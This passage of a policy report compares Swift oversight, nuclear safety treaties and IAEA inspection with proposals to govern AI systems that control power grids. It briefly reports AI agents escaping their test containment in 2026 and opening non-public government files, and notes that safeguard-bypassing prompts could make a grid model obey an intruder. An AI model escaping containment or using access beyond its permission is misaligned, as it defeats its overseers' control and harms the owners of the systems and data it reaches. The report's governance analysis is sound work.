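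The new Belgian law would probably not have changed the outcome in 2018. The version Van den Heuvel tabled requires a provider to have objective, public and risk-based criteria for access to its services. Swift could name exposure to American sanctions as a risk. If the National Bank rejected that and ordered the Iranian banks reconnected, Swift would have to choose between a Belgian fine and losing the dollar business of its owners.

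### A college of regulators for an AI developer

Supervisors often call such a standing group a college. Suppose twenty countries formed one to oversee a developer whose AI model balances the power grid in each.

The college could ask for much of what Swift's overseers receive, such as incident reports, security audits, notice of planned changes and a week inside the company each year. It could also add up the megawatts the model controls across all twenty grids, a total no national regulator can see from its own grid. A threshold like Belgium's billion messages would be a simple way to decide which developers are important enough to oversee. For grids, it might be set in megawatts under the model's control.

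The Customer Security Programme would also be worth copying. An AI system can do harm because an operator gave it too much permission or let its dispatchers lose their skills, just as Swift delivered false payment orders because one bank had poor security. The developer could require every operator, as a condition of service, to keep fixed limits on the system, practise running the grid by hand, and report on both. Swift's users can ask to see each other's reports before doing business. If grid companies could do the same, a neighbouring company would at least learn that the AI system exists, which the European, American and Chinese rules do not ensure.

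The college would have a harder technical task than Swift's overseers. Swift passes on payment orders that others write, so its overseers can check whether each message arrives complete, secret and on time without judging whether the payment was wise. An AI dispatcher writes the orders itself, and a college that checked only security and availability could give a good rating to a model that holds too little power in reserve. The college would need engineers to test the model's decisions on each kind of grid and repeat the tests for every new version, whereas Swift's overseers kept the five expectations of 2007 as their framework into 2025.

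Persuasion would also work less well on AI developers. Swift's customers own it and lose money when it fails. An AI developer's investors may care more about growth than about a blackout abroad, and power regulators don't have the everyday influence over them that central banks have over banks. The college would therefore need a law behind it sooner than Swift's overseers did. Belgium's law covers only providers established in Belgium, so a similar law for an American developer would have to come from Congress. Belgium, a small country, let its partners help decide what its law should contain. The United States has more power over its companies and less need for partners, and in June 2026 it took two AI models offline without telling its allies.

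Countries that buy AI can also gain leverage over a foreign supplier through its customers. Under an EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, European authorities named 19 technology suppliers in November 2025 whose services are systemically important and hard to replace, according to Vixio's *Latest Payments News*. They include the European arms of American cloud companies. If such a supplier leaves serious risks unresolved, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service. Power regulators could agree to do the same with an AI model. The threat would be credible only while grid companies could manage without the model, so it would weaken as dispatchers lost practice at doing so.

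Even with these powers, a college like Swift's could not stop a grid company in one member's country from giving the model wider control than the other members thought safe, because the college would not license operators. It also could not stop the developer's home government from cutting off a country's access. It could make losing access easier to survive by requiring each operator to keep its own copy of the model, where the developer allowed that. The Russian banks had ten days to prepare in 2022, but users of Fable 5 had less than five hours, and a grid company would be wise to plan for the shorter time.

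## Nuclear power: national licences and international inspection

Unlike Swift, nuclear reactors need a licence, which each gets from the country where it stands. People who want AI under international control often ask for "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog in Vienna. The agency is best known for safeguards, the work of inspectors who look for uranium and plutonium that a government might be diverting to bombs. It has little power over whether a reactor is safe to run. It publishes safety standards, sends experts when a government invites them, and organises meetings where states question one another about safety.

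A country that fears its neighbour's AI dispatcher is worried about safety, so it needs to know how the weaker of these arrangements works.

### Each state licenses its own reactors

The Convention on Nuclear Safety grew out of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). It has been in force since October 1996. The treaty text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), places responsibility for a reactor on the state with jurisdiction over it. That state must have a regulator that licenses plants, inspects them, and can suspend or revoke the licence. The state must also keep the regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. A similar separation rule for AI on power grids would be awkward for China, whose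 energy regulator has its own target for getting large models into use.

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a state that plans a reactor must consult the nearby member countries it is likely to affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to make their own assessment. Those countries cannot forbid the reactor. If two members disagree about what the convention requires, they must discuss it at a meeting of the members. The neighbours' rights are about the same as they would be under the International Law Commission's draft articles, except that the convention binds its members. They are still better off than the neighbours of a country that uses an AI dispatcher, because a government hears about a reactor next door before it is built.

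Under the convention, a state that cannot bring an old plant up to standard should plan to shut it down. The state chooses the date and may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account, and no other state can close the reactor.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet government announced it only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may affect other countries, the convention requires the government responsible to tell them immediately what happened, when and where, and then to send them the data they need to protect their people.

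This duty applies only when radioactive material has been released or is likely to be, and the release could matter in another country. On a shared power grid, a warning at that stage would come too late, because a neighbour's instruments register a serious fault within seconds. Early notification for AI would have to cover faults that have not yet caused a blackout. If a grid company caught its AI dispatcher giving a dangerous order, it could warn every other company running the same model, and they might have days to act.

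### Questions every three years

Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety meet about every three years to review one another's nuclear safety. Each member submits a report on its own safety seven and a half months before the meeting. The others can post questions until four months before, and answers are due one month before. At the meeting, the members split into groups, discuss each country's report in confidence, and agree on findings by consensus.

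The latest meeting took place in April 2026. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), members had asked 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. The groups recorded 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. Switzerland's regulator, ENSI (2026), reports, for example, that the country received praise in four areas and one challenge, which was to secure enough technical expertise in the long term.

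Of the 98 members, 11 did not attend, 13 sent no report, and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their reports would have been short. But countries without reactors are still at risk from reactors elsewhere, so they have good reason to question those who run them, though many probably lack the experts to do so. Countries that merely share a grid with an AI system could participate just as little, unless someone pays for the staff to read the reports.

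According to the IAEA, members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety have acknowledged that its peer review depends on each country reporting accurately on itself. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed members in 2010 for *Nuclear Safety*, half of those that replied said the lack of performance measures limited the convention's usefulness. In 2026 the review groups were still judging countries in different ways.

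The convention also provides for no one to take a government's place when it loses control of its own plant. One member told the 2026 meeting that it could meet its obligations only in part, because it had lost control of an installation through armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) attributes the problem to Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which stops Ukrainian regulators from doing their job. Some members disputed the report on the plant.

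### The amendment that failed

After the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, Switzerland tried to tighten the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its amendment would have required states to design and build reactors so that an accident would not cause long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and to apply the same objective to existing plants. In 2014 two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on the amendment.

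The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and worked by consensus. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that members could not agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. The declaration sets a similar aim for new plants, but for existing ones it calls only for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". It is a political commitment, which members follow "as appropriate".

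The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. The Swiss regulator also named China and India as opponents. A Reuters report, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, quotes a senior American official who said that ratifying an amendment would distract members from getting every country to take full part in the reviews. Critics of the amendment also said that American industry had already spent billions of dollars on safety since Fukushima. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought some governments would have struggled to get the amendment approved at home, and that many feared the cost of refitting old reactors.

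ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, explained that the countries willing to accept the amendment were mostly those without reactors and those whose own law already required as much. The amendment would therefore have changed little for most of its supporters. A rule limiting AI in control rooms could easily face the same problem, with support from countries that use no AI and opposition from those that use the most.

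Switzerland's supporters could have pressed for a strict treaty among the willing, but the opponents would not have ratified it. Rafael Grossi, the conference's president and now head of the IAEA, warned against a two-speed regime. Such a treaty would have done very little for a country beside an old reactor in a state that had not joined. The declaration at least obliged every member to address the same principles in later reports. By Grossi's account, nearly all the members with reactors had by then re-examined their plants or promised to. They did this under national law, with a disaster fresh in their minds and no new treaty.

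### How inspectors count uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. To judge how much missing material should cause alarm, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it is measured by the amount of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kilograms in less enriched uranium, which needs much more work to make into a bomb.

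The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. The values depend partly on how much inspection states are willing to fund and accept.

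Checking starts with the state's own books. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes how an operator divides a plant into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and regularly measures what is there. Suppose, for illustration, that an area in a plutonium fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms, receives 600 and ships 580. It should hold 1,020. If the operator finds 1,014, the "material unaccounted for" is 6 kilograms:

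1,000 + 600 − 580 − 1,014 = 6

Measurements are never exact, so the gap has to be compared with the expected error. If the standard deviation of the error is 1.5 kilograms, a 6-kilogram gap is four times that, and somebody has to explain it. If the standard deviation is 8 kilograms, the same gap is unremarkable, and a thief could take a whole significant quantity without creating a gap that stood out.

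The agency's inspectors therefore take their own measurements as well as checking the state's figures. At a reactor, they can count the separate pieces of fuel. According to NTI's *Treaty Verification*, they put seals on equipment to reveal tampering and may install cameras where a plant stores its spent fuel. They also collect samples, such as dust from a wall, which can contain particles of uranium more highly enriched than anything the state has declared. Slides from a 2021 meeting of the American Nuclear Society list 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in use. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

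### Iran after the inspectors left

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes these events. Iran has since kept the inspectors away from nearly everything.

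The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Weapons usually need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level was already done. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the diversion of even one such quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By 30 July 2025 it was telling Iran that the check of the stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

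An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 briefly let inspectors back into almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran, though not the bombed ones. On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran ended the agreement the same day. Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

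By June 2026 the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It was relying partly on commercial satellite images, which had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. In November it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This reflects the agency's lack of information and is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb, which Iran denies.

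The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. When the council took up the matter in October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda. They lost, but either can veto sanctions. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

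Iran argues that the attacks have made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the damaged sites would stay closed until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. The agency replies that no state may suspend its safeguards duties under any circumstances. The agency has the better legal case, but Iran's argument points to a real weakness in the inspection system. Inspected states need to believe that openness makes them no less safe, and two governments bombed sites that Iran had declared. A government that expects its declarations to be used to choose targets has a reason to declare less, whether or not that is Iran's motive.

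Inspectors can raise an alarm, as they did in Iran before and after the attacks, but the response depends on governments that may disagree or go to war. A body that inspected AI in control rooms would have the same limitation, and it would probably lose access when relations between neighbouring countries were at their worst.

### What could take the place of uranium

Approving an AI dispatcher is much more like licensing a reactor than counting plutonium, because the reviewer has to judge whether the system will behave well on a particular grid, with particular staff, under strain. In nuclear safety, states make that judgement themselves, and others can only ask questions. The strong powers people want when they call for an IAEA for AI, such as surprise visits and seals on equipment, belong to safeguards, where inspectors check whether nuclear material is where the state said it would be,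 not whether the reactor is well run.

States had reasons to accept international inspection but not foreign licensing. Each gained from knowing that its rivals were not secretly making bombs, and measuring uranium gives foreigners no say over a country's electricity, whereas a foreign licence would. Proposals for AI inspectors therefore need to name what they would inspect.

Proposals for international inspection of AI usually focus on advanced computer chips. These are physical objects, few companies make them, and training a leading model takes a great many. An agency could count chips, somewhat as the IAEA counts nuclear fuel, to find out who was training the most powerful models. The count would be little help in overseeing AI in control rooms, because a small model on a few machines might be enough to open breakers across a whole country.

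The accounting that inspectors use for nuclear material is less suited to trained models, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The records would still match the inventory, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

On a grid, the closest equivalent to nuclear material is an AI system's permission to change power without a person's approval. Operators could declare how many megawatts each system is allowed to change in this way, and a regional centre or a college of regulators could add up the figures. The 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve on Europe's continental grid would be a sensible "significant quantity", the term nuclear inspectors use for roughly enough material to make a bomb. Inspectors could then look for something like diversion, such as a grid company declaring a system as an adviser but allowing it to send orders.

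An AI system's permissions are harder to track than plutonium. An engineer can widen them in seconds and narrow them again before a visit, so inspectors would depend on tamper-proof records and on technical checks that are still immature. A correct declaration would also give less assurance than it does for nuclear material, because an AI system can black out two countries using only its declared permissions, whereas plutonium that stays in its declared place cannot be used in a bomb. Inspection could limit the size of a mistake, but whoever issues the licence would still have to judge how likely one is as part of assessing safety.

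### What nuclear regulators have agreed about AI

Nuclear regulators have begun to face this question in the plants they oversee. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), this was the first time regulators from different countries had written joint principles on AI for the nuclear sector.

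The three regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without people. If a failure could be serious but staff have time to check the output, as when AI helps to design a safety system, the regulators want a robust check every time. If staff have no time to check, as when AI controls or protects the plant, either the AI has to work or a sturdier system has to catch its mistakes.

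The regulators doubted that anyone could prove the AI would work. They wrote that no method existed for calculating the probability that an AI component would fail, and that most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to give much assurance. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but better average performance does not establish how likely a component is to fail. The regulators advised using the simplest technology that does the job and having conventional equipment limit what the AI can do. They also warned that AI at several reactors could fail from the same cause.

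One of their examples concerns an AI system with no control over the reactor. It studies maintenance records and suggests which turbine jobs could be skipped. If the plant skips too many, the turbines shut down unexpectedly more often, and the reactor has to stop each time, which puts unintended strain on its protection systems. A licence that covered only the equipment an AI system can control directly would miss this risk.

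The paper states that if one of the three countries accepts an AI system, the others will not necessarily accept a similar one, and each may want its own assessment. The three are close allies with long-standing cooperation agreements, but they promised only to harmonise their approaches where practicable. The paper sets no requirements and is not official guidance.

Regulators and technical bodies from seven countries worked through a hypothetical case of an AI system that monitors a plant's data for signs of trouble, in a project run by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an OECD body. According to the NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that an AI system's ability to explain itself is not enough where safety is at stake, and that other layers of protection remain essential. They also wanted good evidence about the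 data behind the system. They recommended that working groups write guidance, including on the practical boundaries for AI.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it is also working with French and German experts on AI that sorts reports of past incidents. As in the hypothetical case, the AI informs staff, who remain in charge. Starting with such uses is sensible, but none of this joint work has yet tested how the regulators would handle an application to let AI run part of a reactor.

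At the April 2026 review meeting, the members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety named AI as one of their major common issues. They agreed that the organisation operating a plant must keep the prime responsibility for safety, with competent people overseeing the AI. The meeting's president recommended that each country describe its own situation in its next report, for a meeting in April 2029. By then, developers will have replaced many of the systems the reports describe.

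## Proposals in 2025 and 2026 for international control of AI

Nuclear regulators plan to share their experience with AI again in 2029, but other governments wanted to move faster after AI agents escaped from tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of the system meant to contain them and reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Biometric Update. That autumn, leaders, diplomats, companies and scholars put forward at least half a dozen plans for international control of AI. Most of them concern which models developers may release. Few address the concern of neighbouring grid companies that an AI system might send commands to power stations by itself.

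### A line between advice and action

The clearest proposed rule on infrastructure came from the Athens Roundtable, a conference in London where 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society in 16 countries met privately on 4 December 2025. They discussed "red lines", uses and abilities of AI that nobody should permit, but had no power to adopt them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the organisers' account of the meeting, includes a red line that would forbid advanced AI models from directly controlling critical infrastructure. A model could recommend an action but could not carry it out without human intervention.

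Participants said that a model from an outside supplier with direct access to a power grid could redirect vital resources, by design or by accident. They also said that people can keep finding new wordings that bypass a language model's safeguards, so a model in charge of pumps or breakers might follow an intruder's instructions without the staff noticing.

On the scale used earlier for the balancing system, this rule would let an AI system prepare an order and wait for a dispatcher, but not send the order itself while a dispatcher watched. Read literally, it would also stop AI from scheduling car chargers in Chengdu, where a mistake does little damage, and from balancing loads in milliseconds, which people are too slow to do. But participants wrote the rule for "advanced" models without defining the word, so it might not cover a small model inside a battery controller, even though it would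 cover a language model that made the same decision.

They also discussed a looser version, under which each sector would "strictly limit or prohibit" autonomous control where one error could spread. A regulator could then permit autonomous control of car chargers but not of the national grid. However, two countries that share a grid could set different limits.

The participants did not all agree on these red lines, which the organisers describe as ideas that gathered notable support. The main obstacle they saw for infrastructure was that a country slow to bring AI into its infrastructure may suffer economically and socially, so some governments will hesitate to restrict themselves. Some difficulties they raised about other red lines also apply here. Governments may invoke national security, national laws may create loopholes, and companies may call their systems trade secrets. In discussing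 weapons, they noted how hard it is to tell whether a person reviews a machine's decision or approves it without review.

Participants broadly agreed on starting without a treaty. Governments could write red lines into purchasing contracts, loan conditions and the rules for each sector. For a power grid, a loan condition may be the most useful, because a development bank could apply it to a grid company whose government had not signed any agreement. Participants also discussed licensing private certifiers to check whether AI companies stay within limits that governments set. A company that failed the check could lose its operating licence.

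### What governments have put their names to

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 20 other signatories, including Germany's chancellor, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and Australia's Anthony Albanese. The signatories want companies to test frontier models, the most capable ones, before release and to open them to independent evaluators. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model's abilities cross agreed thresholds.

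An institution with those powers could convene governments but could not forbid anything. The appeal does not mention infrastructure, though its signatories hold that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control". A grid company could say that it already meets this requirement by having a dispatcher watch the system.

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a treaty sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detail for later. Governments adopted one for climate change in 1992 and agreed binding targets for richer countries only five years later, in Kyoto. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Balakrishnan called for testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems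 may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong.

Singapore's proposal is the most promising of the governments' plans for a country worried about its neighbour's AI dispatcher, because those limits concern how people use a system as well as its release. But Balakrishnan did not say what the limits would be. Biometric Update points out that it is also not settled whether one country would have to accept another's evaluation, or whether an international body could enforce anything. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, and the next UN dialogue on governing AI is in May 2027.

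The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 differs from both in that companies signed it too. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). They declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised early warnings of serious incidents and a public store of test results (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026).

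Governments also undertook to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. If they do, hospitals in a neighbouring country might know whom to sue after a blackout, and developers and grid companies that expected to pay damages would have a reason to be careful. The promise to build in shutdown mechanisms is less reassuring for a grid, because the Paris commitments as reported do not include a fallback for the grid operator if the AI is shut down.

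Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué set no timetable for keeping these promises and no penalties for breaking them. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. A defender could answer that ten companies would not have signed a text with penalties, and that a public promise gives journalists and courts something to quote. Such a promise is worth having, but a neighbour could not use it to stop anything.

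Britain wants a wider agreement when it chairs the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact has no agreed text yet, so its effect on critical infrastructure depends on how governments define control. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in December. If other governments reason the same way, each will wait for the others before passing its own law.

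China and the United States have offered even less detail. After a summit in September, the US announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that both countries needed "joint guardrails" but did not specify any. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this was not in any written statement. The Chinese phrase is broad enough to cover power grids, but without a shared text nobody could show that either country had broken its commitment.

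### Certifying countries instead of systems

Scholars have proposed stronger ways to compel governments through trade. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed that countries should have to pass an international audit of their AI rules to keep access to global markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks, or deceive its makers about any of these. It also places the burden of proof on developers.

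A grid company could let AI run its whole control room without crossing these lines. The ban on seeking power might apply if the system widened its own range of action, for example by drawing on a neighbouring grid's reserves without permission, but it would not apply if managers had granted that range.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explained how such an audit could work. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries rather than companies or AI projects. A few states would found the organization and agree on minimum standards for regulating AI, and it would then judge whether each country's regulation met them. The standards could bar members from importing goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries and from selling those countries inputs such as specialised chips. The pressure on outsiders would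 therefore grow as more countries joined. According to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), the plan left out military AI on the view that it needs separate rules.

Robert Trager, who helps run an AI governance programme at Oxford, returned to the idea in an article in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. He wants a standards body for AI modelled on those for aviation, shipping and finance, and thinks governments could set one up within months. His main example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF judges whether each country's laws and regulators do their job, without inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks avoid blacklisted countries because a bank that mishandles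 a risky customer can be fined billions and lose its access to dollars. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

For AI, members would write standards into their own law. Trager suggests these could ban models that threaten critical infrastructure and require outside safety assessments. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea could withhold memory, and others could withhold cloud computing or the best models. Because laws are public, the body could check, without sending inspectors to California, whether American law requires companies to report incidents.

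Checking laws is easier than checking conduct. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) monitor whether countries adopt good rules, but only sometimes whether they enforce them. Someone reading American aviation law in 2016 would have found thorough rules for certifying aircraft but learned nothing about MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Trager would add data from companies that supply computing power and information from leading developers. Like a count of chips, these would reveal little about the permissions a grid company had given a small model.

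| Proposal | Who would decide | About what | Power to compel | Does it cover AI control of infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens red line | Each government, possibly with licensed certifiers | What AI may do without a person | National law, contracts and loan conditions | Yes, directly |
| September appeal | Developers and governments, perhaps an international body later | Testing of frontier models and reports of incidents | None so far | Only through a general principle of human control |
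| Singapore's convention | The states that join | Testing, and limits on autonomous systems | Open to negotiation | Possibly, through the limits |
| Paris Call | Each signatory for itself | Testing, shutdown, warnings and liability | None | Indirectly, through liability |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Not settled | Not settled |
| US–Chinese statements | The two governments | Human control, mainly of military decisions | None | Not explicitly |
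| IDAIS statement | National regulators, with an international audit | Five dangerous kinds of behaviour | Loss of market access | Only if a system seeks undue power |
| Trager's standards body | Member states | Whether each country regulates AI well enough | Loss of trade in AI technology | If members write a standard for it |

### The shared grid under two of the proposals

Suppose first that the host state of the balancing system adopts the Athens red line. The grid company may keep the system, but a dispatcher must approve every order. If the system prepares an order every ten seconds and a careful check takes one minute, the company needs six dispatchers checking orders at all times. It will probably be tempted to have one person approve every order without checking it, which would satisfy the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose.

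A better response would be to redesign the work so that the AI system proposes a plan every 15 minutes, which would give one dispatcher ample time to examine each plan. Ordinary controllers with fixed rules would make the second-to-second corrections. The company would keep most of the benefit of better forecasting but lose whatever the AI could have gained by reacting faster.

The neighbouring country would be safer from an intruder who took over the model, because the model could no longer send orders. It would be less well protected against bad advice. If the plan held too little power in reserve and the dispatcher missed this, the shortfall would still affect the neighbour. E.ON's staff made all their own decisions in 2006, and the resulting power failure still spread to other countries. The red line would also give the neighbour no right to learn that the system exists, unless the host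 state's law added one.

Under Trager's plan, the system could send its own orders if the member states allowed it. Suppose both countries join the standards body, and its members go beyond the standards Trager suggests by adopting a rule for control rooms. The rule requires an outside assessor to test any AI system before it controls critical infrastructure, and again after major updates. The host state writes this into its law, and the grid company has to pay for the test and wait for the result. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the developer assess its own system.

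The neighbour would help write the standard and could complain if the host state's regulator ignored it. But the body certifies countries, so a country would be unlikely to lose its certificate over one careless grid company, and the neighbour still could not block the system.

The penalty could also hurt the country that complained. If the host state lost its certificate and a foreign developer had to stop serving the grid company, the balancing system could shut down, and both countries would face the resulting power shortage. Members could avoid this by exempting systems already in use or by giving a year's notice, though either would weaken the threat. The penalty would also be weaker if the grid company ran its own copy of the model to protect against a shutdown like that of Fable 5, because if it lost its supplier, it would at first lose only the updates.

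### Who has not signed, and whether they might

Neither the United States nor China signed the September appeal, and neither was among the first signatories of the Paris Call, although Bessent attended the Paris meeting. Google and Meta did not sign in Paris either. Britain, France, Japan and India are not on the list of signatories published with the September appeal. France's absence would matter for a shared grid because Germany's grid connects to Spain's through France. Both texts remain open to new signatories, and the French and British governments have since promoted their own plans, so absence from one list does not show opposition to the idea.

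The usual explanation for American and Chinese reluctance is mistrust. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) asks whether Washington would accept a freeze on AI development that it could not confirm Beijing was honouring, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies led. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each country would need evidence from technical checks to be confident enough that the other was also constrained.

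Both arguments concern the race to build stronger models, and a rival would give up much less by keeping a person in its control rooms than by slowing its best laboratories. If Chinese dispatchers approved every order on China's grid, the United States would gain no military advantage. The two countries do not share a grid, and each has its own reasons to avoid blackouts. The grid does have some effect on the race, since data centres need a great deal of electricity and a better-run grid can supply more of it. Infrastructure is still a good place to start, but the same lack of rivalry means that neither country has much reason to bargain for the other's restraint.

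Trade might bring in countries that otherwise see little reason to join. Trager expects that China and the United States would probably join a standards body, especially if their trading partners did. They would not have to admit foreign inspectors, and they would help to write rules that others would apply to them anyway. Economic pressure of this kind worked in finance partly because banks everywhere need dollars. No group of countries has equally firm control over something that all AI developers need, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has let others download it.

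China has a further objection. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report written largely by Chinese contributors, calls for a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that makes countries less willing to cooperate. It also mentions China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. A standards body that punished countries by withholding chips would use the tool the report criticises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the report's two leaders, also co-wrote the 2023 certification plan, so scholars can work on both sides of this disagreement. China would be more likely to accept a version that began with rewards, such as easier access to chips for certified countries.

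### Deadlock or a small founding group

CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that Balakrishnan wants the UN to lead because it is the only top-level institution to which all countries belong. Universal membership also brings every opponent into the negotiations. Some participants at the Athens Roundtable feared that non-democratic states would stall talks or dilute the standards. Democracies can do this too, as when the United States and others opposed the nuclear safety amendment that failed in 2015.

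A small group can act sooner, as the G7 did when it founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, but it writes rules that other countries then have to follow. FATF has 40 members and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, so roughly 160 follow the rules of a body they do not belong to. A similar body for AI would probably include the countries that make chips and models, while most countries with a power grid only buy them.

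Countries that only buy AI have had little say so far. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, it heard from the heads of AI companies and one independent scientist. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* objects that, apart from member states' representatives, nobody spoke for the global South or civil society. The UN dialogue in Geneva in July was broader, with 170 countries. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) call for a trust fund to pay for poorer countries' delegates, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. That would help, because governments without experts ask few questions in the nuclear reviews.

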